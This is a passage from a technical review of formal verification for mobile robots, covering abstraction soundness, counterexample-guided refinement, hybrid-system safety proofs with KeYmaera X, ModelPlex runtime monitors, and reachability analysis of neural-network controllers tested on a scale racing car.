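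The same argument shows that "some run" claims carry over only from the robot to the abstract model. Every concrete run has an abstract partner, so if the robot can do something, the abstract model contains a run in which it does. But an abstract run may have no concrete partner, so finding one proves nothing about the robot. Some claims mix the two forms, such as "from every reachable state, the robot could still get back to its charger". These carry over in general only if the relation is a bisimulation. In the experience of Clarke and colleagues, requiring such an exact match leaves very little room to simplify the model.

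The model must also have no deadlocks, meaning states with no next state. Grumberg requires this because the proof covers only endless runs. If a modeller lets a run end when the robot collides, no endless run contains a collision, so G(no collision) is true even of a robot that crashes immediately. Adding a step from the final state to itself, as Clarke and colleagues do for programs that finish, makes the run endless, so the checker can find the crash.

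Abstraction can also hide a deadlock. If the example robot jammed at its second touch, (1, 1) would have no next state. But (1, low) would still have one, because (1, 0) leads to (3, 1), so a deadlock search of the abstract model would find nothing. If the modeller first adds a step from (1, 1) to itself, (1, low) also gets a step to itself, and the checker reports that the robot may stay there forever.

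### Three claims about the example robot

"The robot never collides" is true of the low/high model, since none of its five states has distance 0. By the theorem, it is also true of the robot.

The claim "touches eventually stop", or F G(no touch), is false in the low/high model because a run can cycle forever from (3, low) to (2, low) to (1, low) and back to (3, low). The robot touches only two obstacles, so this run is a spurious counterexample, a violation that no run of the concrete model can produce.

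The claim "some run has three touches" is true of the low/high model, because the same cycle can repeat to give any number of touches, but it is false of the robot.

The robot can take each step in the cycle from some state, but it can't take the steps one after another. It can touch an obstacle at a low weight and still have a low weight afterwards only if the weight was 0 before. To do it again, it would have to start from 0 again.

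### Repairing the abstract model

A false alarm shows where the model is too coarse. Counterexample-guided refinement uses this information automatically. The method, which Grumberg describes in detail, repeats three steps:

1. Check the claim on the abstract model. If it is true there, stop, because it is also true of the concrete model.
2. If the checker returns a counterexample, try to follow it in the concrete model. If this succeeds, stop, because the claim is false.
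3. Otherwise, split an abstract state so that this counterexample is no longer possible, and return to the first step.

To follow a counterexample, the program keeps a set of the concrete states the robot could be in at each point. For the cycle of touches, the sets are:

| Abstract state | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, low) | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | none |
| (2, low) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | |
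| (1, low) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | |

After the second touch, the robot can only be in (3, 2), where the weight is high. No concrete state fits the third round, so the counterexample is spurious.

The program can check an endless cycle by trying a limited number of rounds. Grumberg's rule sets the limit at one more than the smallest number of concrete states behind any abstract state on the cycle. Here each abstract state stands for two concrete ones, so three rounds are enough. If the robot could complete three rounds, it would pass through the same group of two states three times, so it would be in one of them at least twice and could repeat everything in between forever.

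The sets also show which state to split. The run got stuck at (1, 1), which Grumberg calls a dead-end state because the robot can reach it but cannot continue from it to (3, low). The other state in the group, (1, 0), is a "bad" state. It does lead to (3, low), but the robot is not in it at that point of the run. The abstract model raised a false alarm because it combined the transition into (1, 1) with the transition out of (1, 0), so the new model must separate the two states. Splitting "low" into 0 and 1 at every distance restores the original eight-state model, in which the touches stop, but checking this claim then takes as many states as it did without abstraction.

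When a group also contains states that are neither dead-end nor bad, finding the split that adds the fewest new groups is NP-complete. Grumberg suggests putting these irrelevant states with the bad ones, which is not always the best choice but works well in practice. The process always ends for a finite model because each group can be split only a finite number of times. In the worst case, as here, it ends with the concrete model, but on larger systems it can stop much earlier. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, the paper that introduced the method, reports competitive results on designs that included a Fujitsu chip component with about 500 latches and 10,000 lines of code.

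A different choice at the start would have avoided the problem. Suppose the modeller keeps the exact weight and drops the distance, recording only whether the robot is approaching an obstacle or touching it:

| Abstract state | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| approaching, weight 0 | itself, or touching with weight 0 |
| touching, weight 0 | approaching, weight 1 |
| approaching, weight 1 | itself, or touching with weight 1 |
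| touching, weight 1 | approaching, weight 2 |
| approaching, weight 2 | itself |

This model also has five states, but it gives different results:

| Claim | The robot | Low/high weight, exact distance | Exact weight, no distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never collides | true | true | true |
| Touches eventually stop | true | false | true |
| Some run has three touches | false | true | false |
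| The weight eventually reaches 2 | true | false | false |

Settling depends on the weight never decreasing, which the second model preserves. Refining the low/high model would not have produced the second one, because refinement only splits groups and never merges separate states. So what the initial model leaves out still matters, even when a program does the refining.

### Replacing the map with the robot's surroundings

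The Glasgow group removed the map using a method that Kirwan calls agent-centric abstraction and presents as the thesis's main contribution. It describes the environment from the robot's position instead of describing the robot's position in the environment. Kirwan proves the method sound by giving a simulation relation, then uses the method to generate an abstract model of the learning robot.

The method can work because the robot's own movement determines how a stationary obstacle shifts relative to it. Suppose an obstacle is p units ahead of the robot and q units to its left. The robot drives s units forward and then turns left by an angle φ. The obstacle's new relative position is

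p′ = (p − s)·cos φ + q·sin φ

q′ = −(p − s)·sin φ + q·cos φ

For example, if an obstacle is 30 cm ahead and 5 cm to the left, and the robot drives 10 cm and turns left by 90°, the obstacle is then 5 cm ahead and 20 cm to the right. The formulas don't contain the robot's coordinates or compass heading, so a model can track the obstacle without them.

A soundness proof is easiest to follow in a simplified case, where the robot has at most one obstacle in range. A concrete state consists of the map, the robot's position and heading, and the learned weight. An abstract state consists of the weight and either the relative position of the obstacle in range or "nothing in range". The relation H pairs each concrete state with the abstract state that describes it. The proof must then establish the three conditions.

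- **Start states.** The abstract model must allow every view that the robot could have at the start on any permitted map. If it may start right beside an obstacle, that view has to be included.
- **Labels.** Whether the robot is touching something depends only on relative positions, so both models agree on it. They could not agree on a fact such as "the robot is in the north half of the arena".
- **Steps.** If an obstacle stays in range, both models move it by the same formulas. If it drops out of range, both have "nothing in range". If a new one comes into range, the abstract model must have a step for every place where that could happen.

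The third condition holds only if the obstacles stand still and are far enough apart that two are never in range together. No obstacle may appear in the middle of the sensing range, as one could if another had been hiding it. The robot's reaction must also depend only on what is in range and on stored values that the abstract state includes, such as the weight and the contents of the signal filters. If a map breaks the spacing rule, the robot can step into a state with two obstacles in range. No abstract state corresponds to this one, so the proof fails for that map. To complete the proof, the modeller must therefore state the environment class exactly.

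One model can cover many environments because the concrete start states may include every permitted map. The map never changes during a run, and the abstract states omit it. If the three conditions hold for all these starts, a single search of the abstract model proves the claim for every map in the class, so nobody has to build a concrete model for each map. Kirwan and colleagues use their abstraction this way and call the soundness proof vital but "often omitted". Without the proof, "no errors" might mean only that the abstract model is missing the step that leads to the error.

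However, the abstract model doesn't record obstacles the robot has passed. A robot circling a real arena finds an obstacle at the same spot on every lap or on none. In the abstract model, the obstacle can be there on the first lap, gone on the second and back on the third. This doesn't affect claims that depend only on the current approach, such as "the reflex always acts before a collision". But it can cause false alarms about settling, because touches could keep occurring in an order that is impossible on any map. Recording the passed obstacles would rule out these false alarms, but it would bring back part of the map and the states that go with it.

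Researchers have used similar abstractions for groups of robots. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, verify a claim for a swarm of any size by checking one abstract model, which may be much smaller than a model of the swarm itself. This works because the robots all behave alike, so it doesn't matter which robot is in which state. Russo, in *Abstraction in Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems*, merges states and actions within each agent separately and proves that the abstract system simulates the concrete one. Russo's theorems also cover claims about what the agents know.

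### Which abstraction suits which claim

| Claim | Abstraction that preserves it |
|---|---|
| The robot never collides | any simulation that keeps collisions visible |
| The weight never exceeds a bound | a simulation whose weight groups do not straddle the bound |
| The weight eventually settles | a simulation that records every change in the exact weight |
| The robot will reach a goal | a simulation without deadlocks, usually with a fairness assumption |
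| The robot can reach a goal | a bisimulation, or a model that contains only possible runs |
| The probability of an event | one that merges only states with matching probabilities |
| The robot learns within a number of steps | a simulation that matches single steps |

**Collision freedom** is the easiest claim to preserve. An abstract cell may contain positions where the robot collides and others where it doesn't, which breaks the rule about labels, but the modeller can mark the whole cell as a collision. This may produce false alarms, but if the robot never enters a marked cell, it never collides.

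But a grid that rounds positions to the nearest point is generally not an abstraction in this sense. Suppose the cells are 1 unit wide and the robot moves 0.94 units to the right. If it starts at the left edge of a cell, it stays in that cell, but if it starts in the middle, it reaches the next one. An abstraction must include both steps, and a model that rounds after each move includes only one, so the preservation theorem doesn't apply.

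**Bounds on the weight** require suitable groups. The low/high model cannot express "the weight never exceeds 2", because "high" includes 2 and everything above it. The groups "0 to 2" and "3 or more" can express this bound but may not be enough to prove it. A model built from the program text would include a touch at weight 2, which raises the weight to 3, because these groups don't show that a robot with weight 2 always turns away in time. Keeping 0, 1 and 2 separate makes the bound provable.

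**Settling** is easy to get wrong because the label "the last step changed the weight" has to refer to the exact weight. The robot's first touch raises the weight from 0 to 1, but both values are in the low group, so a modeller who compared only groups would count this as no change. If obstacles can also come into range at distance 1, the weight can rise forever while changing group only once, and that modeller's checker would wrongly report that the weight settles.

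Capping the weight, which produced a false proof earlier, fails for the same reason. When the robot's weight goes from 10 to 11, the capped model stays at 10 and records no change. The concrete and abstract steps have different labels, so there is no simulation relation. Grouping all weights of 10 or more into one abstract value avoids this if every touch in that group still counts as a change. The checker then finds an endless cycle of changes and correctly rejects the claim.

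**Reaching a goal** may mean that the robot will get there or that it can. The claim that it will get there covers every run, so a proof of it carries over. But merging states often creates loops in which the abstract robot makes no progress. In the model without distances, it can approach the first obstacle forever, so "the weight eventually reaches 2" fails there. The real distance falls at each step, so the modeller can add a fairness assumption that every approach to an obstacle at weight 0 or 1 ends in a touch. The claim then holds, but the assumption needs separate justification.

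"Can" is a claim about some run, and existential abstraction may include runs that the robot is unable to follow. This is a problem for a planner that takes its plan from a counterexample, because the robot has to be able to follow that run. For these claims the abstraction has to leave steps out instead of adding them. One way is to include a step from one group to another only if every state in the first group has a step into the second. In the low/high model, this removes both steps out of (1, low), because neither is possible from both weights. The remaining steps are enough to prove that some run has a touch, but not that some run has two, although the robot's own run does.

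A simulation relation is not enough to preserve **probabilities**, because it records only whether a step is possible. In the low/high model, a touch at "low" has two outcomes. If the modeller gives each a probability of 1/2, the chance of three or more touches is 1/4, but for the robot it is zero. The average number of touches is two in both cases, so comparing only the averages would not reveal the mistake.

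Merging is exact if all the states in a group have the same probability of moving into each other group. Otherwise, the modeller can leave open which state in the group the robot is in and calculate the highest and lowest probabilities over all possible choices. These bounds are valid but may be useless. For three touches in the low/high model, they are 0 and 1. The thesis *Parameterised model checking of probabilistic multi-agent systems* uses overapproximations, which are abstract models that allow extra behaviour, for swarms of unknown size that act partly at random.

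Whether a claim about **speed of learning** survives depends on what one abstract step stands for. The example robot's weight reaches 2 after six steps. If each concrete step matches one abstract step, any limit the checker proves on the number of steps in the abstract model also applies to the robot. The checker can't prove such a limit for either five-state model, because both have cycles that delay learning indefinitely.

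A modeller could instead treat each encounter with an obstacle as a single step, so that the weight goes from 0 to 1 to 2. "The weight reaches 2 within two steps" is true of this model but false of the robot. Claims about the order of events can still carry over, as long as they don't use the operator X ("at the next moment"). *Stuttering Abstraction for Model Checking* (Nejati, Gurfinkel and Chechik) explains that giving up X makes smaller abstractions possible. "The robot touches at most two obstacles" remains true in this model because it does not depend on how many steps pass between touches.

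## Does the guarantee hold for the physical robot?

A simulation relation matches the states and steps of one model to those of another. A physical robot has no defined list of states and steps to match, so nobody can prove such a relation between a model and the robot. A property proved for the model can therefore still fail on the robot.

### A verified model that collided

*Software for Safe Mobile Robots with ROS 2 and Rebeca* (Sharovarskyi, 2020) describes a robot that finds obstacles with a laser scanner and plans a path around them. Sharovarskyi modelled the robot in Rebeca, a language for components that exchange messages, and the model checker searched 4,674 states without finding a collision. Sharovarskyi then translated the model by hand into a program for ROS 2, a software framework for robots. When the program ran in Gazebo, a simulator that includes physics, the robot collided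 with obstacles.

The model represented the robot as a point, so a path right beside an obstacle was safe in the model but not for a robot with width. Sharovarskyi fixed this by having the program treat the area around each obstacle as occupied. The model also used whole-number coordinates, so the program needed extra code to convert the simulator's decimals.

After these problems were fixed, the next was that the robot could roll over when it turned sharply. Sharovarskyi added code to smooth out changes of speed and steady the robot when it started to shake. A modeller could have included the robot's width from the start, but no search of this model could have found that the robot might roll over, because none of the model's variables described its balance.

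*Model-Based Development & Verification of ROS2 Robotic Applications Using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, 2023) concludes that model checking is necessary but not sufficient to rule out failures in the real system. A fault in a faithful model should also exist in the robot, but a model without faults only makes us more confident in the design.

### Collisions between two steps

A model that represents the robots' shape correctly can still miss a collision if it only compares positions at the end of each step. Suppose two robots, each 0.4 metres long, face each other with their centres 1 metre apart, and each drives 1 metre forward in one step. They swap places, so their centres are 1 metre apart both before and after the step, and the check finds no collision. The real robots would have hit each other after driving 0.3 metres each.

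Smaller steps prevent this. Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, use a grid on which robots can also move diagonally, and they require

cell width < robot length / √2

so that even a diagonal step is shorter than the robot. Their robots are squares with sides of 0.4 metres, so the cells have to be narrower than 0.283 metres. They chose 0.255 metres. Two robots that meet head-on now overlap at the end of at least one step.

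Trinh and colleagues write that a check on such a grid cannot miss a collision between two cells, but the condition on cell width doesn't quite guarantee this. If one of their robots starts at (0, 0) and drives one cell east while another starts at (−0.255, 0.51) and drives one cell south, their corners overlap by 1.75 cm halfway through the step, but the robots are 11 cm apart before and after it. A 6 cm margin around each robot would catch this collision but would also cause false alarms when robots merely pass close to each other.

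Sensors add a similar gap, because the robot only detects obstacles when a new scan arrives. Trinh and colleagues require each step to take more than two scan periods. With a scan every 100 milliseconds, a step of 0.255 metres must take more than 0.2 seconds, so the robot must drive slower than 1.275 metres per second. They derive this rule from an analogy with signal sampling, and following it doesn't guarantee safety. In one setting, all five robots drove at 0.5 metres per second, and the checker still found a collision. Because the robots had the same speed and waiting time, they tended to arrive at crossings together.

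Trinh and colleagues then ran the corresponding ROS 2 program. In three settings that the checker had found safe, all 15 runs succeeded. In three settings where it had found a collision, 10 of 15 runs failed. This is encouraging, but there were only five runs per setting. A setting with a 40% failure rate would still pass all five about 8% of the time. They had also adjusted the model until it behaved like the program in selected scenarios. The program generated its own laser scans instead of running in a physics simulator such as Gazebo, so the comparison tests the model against the software, not a physical robot.

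### A proof without time steps

Another way to close the gap between steps is to have no steps in the motion. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, let position and speed take any real value and change continuously. Their model is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with separate control decisions. It repeats the following loop any number of times:

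1. Each moving obstacle picks any direction and any speed up to a limit V.
2. The robot does one of three things. It brakes at its full rate b, it stays where it is if it has already stopped, or it picks a new arc and accelerates at rate A. It may accelerate only if a safety condition holds.
3. Everything moves for some time, at most ε, according to differential equations. For the robot these include p′ = s·d and s′ = a, where p is its position, s its speed, d its direction and a the acceleration it has chosen.

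The time ε is the longest the robot can take to revise a decision, including delays in its sensors, computer and motors. The modeller again treats the robot as a point, but here enlarges every obstacle to account for the robot's shape.

This model has infinitely many states, so no program can visit them one by one. Mitsch and colleagues use a theorem prover called KeYmaera X instead. The main thing a person has to supply is an invariant, a statement that stays true however often the loop repeats. For stationary obstacles, the invariant is

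distance > s² / (2b)

The right-hand side is the distance the robot needs to brake to a stop, so the invariant means that the robot can still stop in time. The prover has to show that the invariant is true at the start, that every pass through the loop keeps it true, and that it rules out a collision.

Braking keeps it true. In t seconds of braking the robot covers s·t − b·t²/2, and the distance it still needs in order to stop shrinks by exactly the same amount. Acceleration is more of a problem, because it uses up room and also lengthens the braking distance. The robot may therefore accelerate only if

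distance > s² / (2b) + (A/b + 1) · (A·ε²/2 + ε·s)

In the worst case, the robot accelerates for the full time ε before it can brake, covering a distance of A·ε²/2 + ε·s. The speed it gains lengthens its braking distance by A/b times that amount.

### Putting numbers in

Take a robot that drives at 1 metre per second, accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and can revise its decisions every 0.05 seconds. It needs

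0.5 + 2 · (0.00125 + 0.05) = 0.6025 metres

Chandler's robot could wait up to 0.2 seconds for a new scan. With that delay, the same robot would need 0.94 metres.

Mitsch and colleagues based their model on the dynamic window algorithm, an established method for avoiding obstacles. The algorithm's original rule leaves out the robot's reaction time. It would allow a speed of 1 metre per second with 0.51 metres of room, but a robot that drives on for 0.05 seconds before braking needs 0.55 metres at that speed.

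We can also apply the condition to the robot that Porr and Wörgötter trained in 2003, which drove at about 0.45 metres per second and sensed obstacles up to 15 cm away. At constant speed, A is 0 and the condition requires a distance of s²/(2b) + ε·s. If the robot could brake at 1 metre per second squared and react within 0.05 seconds, it would need 12 cm, which is just within its sensor range. If it took 0.2 seconds to react, it would need 19 cm and could not stop in time for an obstacle straight ahead.

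The example robot avoids collisions only because its reflex acts in time. On a physical robot whose reflex is to brake, this requires a feeler longer than the stopping distance. The finite model has no speeds or braking rates, so it can't be used to check whether the feeler is long enough.

### Who is to blame for a collision?

No robot can always prevent something from running into it while it is standing still. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove several versions of safety, which differ in how much responsibility the robot has for avoiding collisions. The distances below are for the same robot with ε = 0.05, assuming that obstacles move at up to 1 metre per second and, where it matters, brake at 1 metre per second squared after a reaction time of up to 0.5 seconds.

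| Notion | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | it never collides | they stand still | 0.60 m |
| Passive safety | it never collides while it is moving | a top speed | 1.70 m |
| Passive friendly safety | it also leaves them room to stop | a top speed, a braking rate and a reaction time | 2.70 m |
| Passive orientation safety | it never collides while moving with anything that was in view when it chose its path | a top speed | 1.70 m from anything in view |

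The robot takes up to 1.1 seconds to stop, and in that time an obstacle can come 1.1 metres closer. Passive safety differs from static safety only in allowing for this movement, which makes the robot's speed limit much lower. With 1.25 metres of room, the robot can drive at up to 1.48 metres per second among stationary obstacles but only 0.77 among moving ones. With 0.25 metres of room, as in a doorway, the limits are 0.61 and 0.12 metres per second.

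A passively safe robot may still stop right in front of a vehicle that can no longer brake in time. Passive friendly safety rules this out. Its proof also shows that once the robot has stopped, the obstacle can still stop without a collision, but it doesn't guarantee that the obstacle will do so.

Passive orientation safety accounts for blind spots by requiring that the robot can stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its path, because an unseen obstacle may be just outside that area. On an arc of radius r, the robot leaves a field of view of angle γ after driving a distance of γ·r. At 1 metre per second it needs 0.60 metres to stop, so with a 90° view it can't turn more tightly than a radius of about 0.38 metres. Obstacles that start outside the field of view are responsible for keeping clear of the robot.

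### Noisy sensors and weak brakes

So far, the robot has known its position and speed exactly and has had brakes that always work at full strength. Mitsch and colleagues drop these assumptions one at a time and prove passive safety again with a larger distance:

| What is uncertain | Change to the condition | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 1.70 m |
| position, by up to 0.1 m | add 0.1 m | 1.80 m |
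| speed, by up to 0.1 m/s | add 0.1 m/s to the measured speed | 1.92 m |
| motors and brakes, which may work at only 80% | use 80% of the braking rate | 2.10 m |

The last row covers a robot that accelerates at full strength on a good surface and then has to brake on a slippery one. Each row has its own proof, and none of them covers all three kinds of uncertainty at once.

Each error must also stay within a fixed limit. Mitsch and colleagues mention that an engineer can take the limit from a probability distribution, such as two standard deviations, but the proof then gives only a probability of safety. That limit can be much too narrow for a robot that measures its position 20 times a second. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, about 4.6% of them exceed it, which is nearly one per second. Most of these would be harmless, but the proof doesn't cover them.

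A limit on errors doesn't help with an obstacle that the sensors miss completely. The safety condition uses the distance to the nearest obstacle, so if the laser passes through a glass door, the robot checks its distance to whatever is behind the door.

### Compared with model checking

A model checker's search normally covers one choice of speeds, delays and cell sizes, and must be rerun if any of them changes. Mitsch and colleagues leave all these quantities as symbols in their proofs, so one proof holds for every robot that fits the model, whatever its brakes or reaction time.

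But they require more work from the user, who has to find invariants as well as write a model and a property, and may have to simplify the arithmetic by hand. If an attempted proof fails, the user may only have chosen a bad invariant, whereas a counterexample shows that the claim is false of the model.

| Claim | Lines of proof script | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | 12 | 89 s |
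| Passive safety | 12 | 268 s |
| Passive friendly safety | 45 | 407 s |
| Passive orientation safety | 15 | 1,006 s |
| The robot can cross an intersection safely | 234 | 182 s |

These figures don't include the time people spent looking for the invariants, which Mitsch and colleagues call the most important insight in all the proofs. For comparison, the Rebeca model checker took about half a second to search 19,264 states in one of the safe settings with five robots.

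The intersection proof has the longest script because it also has to show that the robot can make progress. An obstacle could park in the intersection forever, so Mitsch and colleagues assume that it always moves at or above some minimum speed. Even then, the proof shows only that some run gets the robot across. To prove that every run does so before a deadline, they had to make the controller accelerate as hard as it can once the obstacle has passed.

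None of these models contains a learned weight, so unlike finite models, they can't show that learning settles or that the robot will stop touching obstacles. But the safety proofs hold however the robot chooses among the actions the condition allows, whether by a fixed rule or by a weight it adjusts as it drives, as long as something enforces the condition.

### Checking the model while the robot drives

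ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, uses the theorem prover to turn a verified model into a monitor, a formula in ordinary arithmetic that the robot evaluates in every control cycle. The formula compares the values measured before and after a step and is true only if the model could have produced the change. If it is false, the robot takes a fail-safe action, such as braking.

Mitsch and colleagues derive such a monitor from their model of passive safety. It checks that the obstacle's measured speed is at most V. It also checks that the controller chose one of the three permitted actions and, if it chose to accelerate, that the distance is large enough.

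Suppose an obstacle is 1.6 metres away and the controller commands the robot to accelerate. The condition requires 1.70 metres, so the monitor rejects the command and the robot brakes. It stops within 0.5 metres, and the obstacle can come at most 1 metre closer in the meantime, which leaves at least 10 cm between them. This works even if the controller is completely unverified, so engineers can also use monitors to constrain a robot that is still learning.

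The model behind the monitor has to allow everything a good controller does. In this model, the robot can only brake fully, stand still or accelerate fully. A controller that accelerates gently would set off the monitor every time, although this is not dangerous. Mitsch and colleagues also prove the safety of a second version of the model, which allows any acceleration up to the maximum. A monitor built from that version would avoid these false alarms.

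This monitor checks the robot's decisions but not its resulting motion. ModelPlex can also produce monitors that compare the motion with the model's equations. If the robot brakes from 1 metre per second at the expected rate, its speed should be 0.95 after 0.05 seconds. If the measured speed is 0.99, the brakes have only a fifth of their expected strength, and the monitor detects the difference at once. For this check, the model has to include the sensors' measurement errors, because otherwise ordinary noise would also set off the monitor.

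Detecting a fault may not be enough to prevent a collision. With brakes that weak, the robot needs 2.5 metres to stop instead of 0.5, and the fail-safe action uses the same brakes. An obstacle moving faster than V may already be too close when the robot first measures its speed. The monitor relies entirely on the robot's own sensors, so it can't detect the glass door either.

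## Can a robot steered by a neural network be checked in the same way?

Engineers usually train a neural-network controller and then freeze its weights. Frozen weights are constants, so they don't need to be part of the model's state, and a proof applies until someone changes them. In this respect the robot is simpler than one whose learned weight changes as it drives.

Working out how the robot steers is the harder part. The example robot turns by w units, which takes no calculation. A network with 21 range readings, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and one steering output has 5,504 weights. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed curve to the sum. With a scanner range of 5 metres and readings rounded to the nearest centimetre, there are about 5 × 10⁵⁶ possible scans, far too many to list the steering angle for each.

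Most of these scans never occur. In a corridor with known walls, the robot's position and heading determine all 21 readings, so a scan depends on only three numbers. But those numbers vary continuously, so a proof has to cover every position in a grid cell, not just its centre.

### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis does this by following a whole set of states at once:

1. Start with a set that contains every permitted start state.
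2. Work out a set that contains every scan the robot could receive from there.
3. Pass that set through the network, layer by layer, to get a range of steering angles.
4. Apply the equations of motion to get a set that contains every possible next state.
5. If this set touches an obstacle, stop without a proof. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so programs enclose them in simpler shapes, such as boxes. An enclosure works like an abstract model with extra behaviour, so it can prove that the robot is safe but can also cause false alarms.

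A tiny network shows how the enclosure error grows. Suppose a robot is x centimetres from the centre line of a corridor and its network has two neurons, with outputs max(0, x) and max(0, −x). This curve, which replaces negative numbers with 0, is called a ReLU. At each step the robot moves sideways by

u = 0.5 · max(0, −x) − 0.5 · max(0, x)

which halves its distance from the centre line. It starts anywhere from −10 to 10. Each neuron's output is then between 0 and 10, so a program that works only with ranges puts u between −5 and 5. Adding this to x gives a range from −15 to 15, although the robot is really between −5 and 5. The program has lost the link between x and u, so it allows a robot at 10 to steer as if it were at −10.

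| Step | Robot's true range (cm) | Enclosure from one interval | Enclosure from twenty 1 cm pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±10 | ±10 | ±10 |
| 1 | ±5 | ±15 | ±5.5 |
| 2 | ±2.5 | ±22.5 | ±3.5 |
| 3 | ±1.25 | ±33.8 | ±2.9 |
| 4 | ±0.6 | ±50.6 | ±3.1 |

If the walls are 50 cm from the centre line, the program can't rule out a collision at step 4, even though the robot is within a centimetre of the centre line by then. Splitting the start range into small pieces and following each one separately delays the problem, but the resulting enclosure is also growing by step 4. Splitting also leads to state explosion, because cutting two coordinates and a heading into 20 parts each gives 8,000 pieces.

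A better remedy is to keep the link between x and u by using a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the starting values plus a small interval for the error. For this network the polynomial −0.5x gives u exactly, so the next position is 0.5x and the enclosure shrinks as it should. For a real network the polynomial is only approximate, and the error interval can still grow from step to step. Manganaris and colleagues report that early tools passed boxes from the network to the motion equations, and their errors compounded rapidly. Later tools, including Sherlock and newer versions of Verisig, adopted Taylor models for this reason.

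### A robot among polygonal obstacles

Another approach is to turn the robot and its network into a finite model. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) did this for a robot with a LiDAR scanner among straight-edged obstacles. The aim was to find every starting state from which the robot never collides.

The first step is to divide the floor into regions so that, within each region, every laser ray hits the same edge wherever the robot is. Suppose a ray points east towards a wall at x = 5, and a box with its upper left corner at (3, 2) blocks the ray when the robot is lower down. To the left of the box, the reading is 5 − x if the robot is above the line y = 2, and 3 − x if it is below. Cutting the floor along that line leaves one linear formula on each side. The program makes such a cut from every corner of every obstacle, for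 every ray. With 12 corners and 298 rays, it produced 142,487 regions in 87 seconds.

The next task is to find which regions the robot can reach from which others in one step. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving 0. Once we fix which ones are on, the whole network is linear, and we can check whether one region is reachable from another using a set of linear inequalities. A network with 32 neurons has 4.3 billion on/off patterns, but in one region that Sun and colleagues tested, only 11 could occur, and their solver found them in 2.8 seconds. The solver tries a pattern, checks the inequalities and, if they conflict, isolates the few that cause the conflict. It can then discard every other pattern with the same conflict.

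| Hidden layers | Neurons in total | Finding the possible patterns in one region | Checking for a possible step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 43 s | 7 s |
| 2 | 102 | 293 s | 11 s |
| 2 | 182 | 12,533 s | 194 s |
| 3 | 62 | 12,620 s | 59 s |

Extra layers slow the check more than extra neurons do. A three-layer network with 62 neurons took as long to check as a two-layer network with 182. Without the list of patterns, nearly all the step checks ran past a one-hour limit.

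The program starts by assuming the robot can move from any region to any other, then removes the moves it can prove impossible. The remaining moves form a model that has a simulation relation with the robot, meaning that it includes every move the robot can actually make between regions. The program then marks the regions that contain obstacles as unsafe, adds every region with a move into an unsafe one, and repeats this until nothing changes. A robot that starts in any remaining region stays safe, however many steps it takes.

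This is a strong guarantee, but Sun and colleagues timed the stages separately and did not report a safe set for a complete robot. With 142,487 regions there are about 20 billion ordered pairs, and adding speed or any other state variable multiplies the number of regions. They reduce the work by testing groups of regions together first. They assume linear motion, a known map and a perfect scanner that always faces the same way, as it can on a drone that moves without turning. Manganaris and colleagues report that discrete models like this have since attracted less attention than reachability methods, which work better on larger systems.

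### A racing car with a laser scanner

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car around a square track of corridors, using only readings from a LiDAR scanner that turned with the car. The car drove at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second, and the network chose a steering angle ten times a second. Training used reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward for each step without a crash and a penalty for steering hard on the straights.

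Two features of the scanner make the enclosure hard to keep small. First, if a wall is 1 metre to the side, a ray that meets it at an angle a from the perpendicular measures 1/cos(a) metres. A heading error of 1° changes the reading by less than a millimetre when a is 0°, but by 27 cm when a is 75°. Second, a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls, depending on where the car is. The analysis then has to follow both cases, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

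Ivanov and colleagues checked whether the car ever comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during a 7-second run, which takes it around one corner. The car could start anywhere in a 20 cm range across the corridor. They split this range into pieces 0.5 cm wide, or smaller if the proof failed, and ran Verisig on each piece.

| Rays | Neurons per hidden layer | Result | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
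| 21 | 64 | 5 of 6 networks verified | 1.1 to 2.4 hours |
| 21 | 128 | 2 of 6 networks verified | 1.0 to 1.7 hours |
| 41 | 64 | 98 of 100 pieces finished | 3.3 hours |
| 41 | 128 | not completed | |
| 61 | 64 or 128 | not completed | |

Ivanov and colleagues put the limit at around 40 rays, although two pieces of the 41-ray problem were still running after 24 hours. A full scan has 1,081 rays. The 100 pieces would have taken about two weeks to run one after another, but an 80-core machine could run many at once. The network took only about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the rest went on the car and its surroundings, especially on working out which rays could hit which walls.

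### What happened on the real car

Ivanov and colleagues then tested all twelve 21-ray networks on the car, in a corridor with the same dimensions as the modeled one. Each network made ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. When a laser ray bounces off a shiny surface, the scanner reports open space in that direction.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
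|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

When the surfaces were covered, the networks that Verisig couldn't verify drove just as safely as the ones it could, so a proof didn't distinguish better networks from worse ones. A failed proof may only mean that the enclosure grew too large. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving in this setting, but their counts support only the weaker conclusion that the model was fairly accurate in that corridor.

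With the surfaces uncovered, one verified network crashed in all ten runs and another was safe in only two. Both had needed the smaller 0.2 cm pieces, which Ivanov and colleagues treat as a sign that a network is sensitive to its inputs. The five networks verified with 0.5 cm pieces were safe in 45 of 50 runs. But all five had been trained with a different algorithm (TD3 instead of DDPG), and the sixth TD3 network did equally well even though the Verisig software had crashed while checking it. The training method may therefore explain the difference just as well as piece size.

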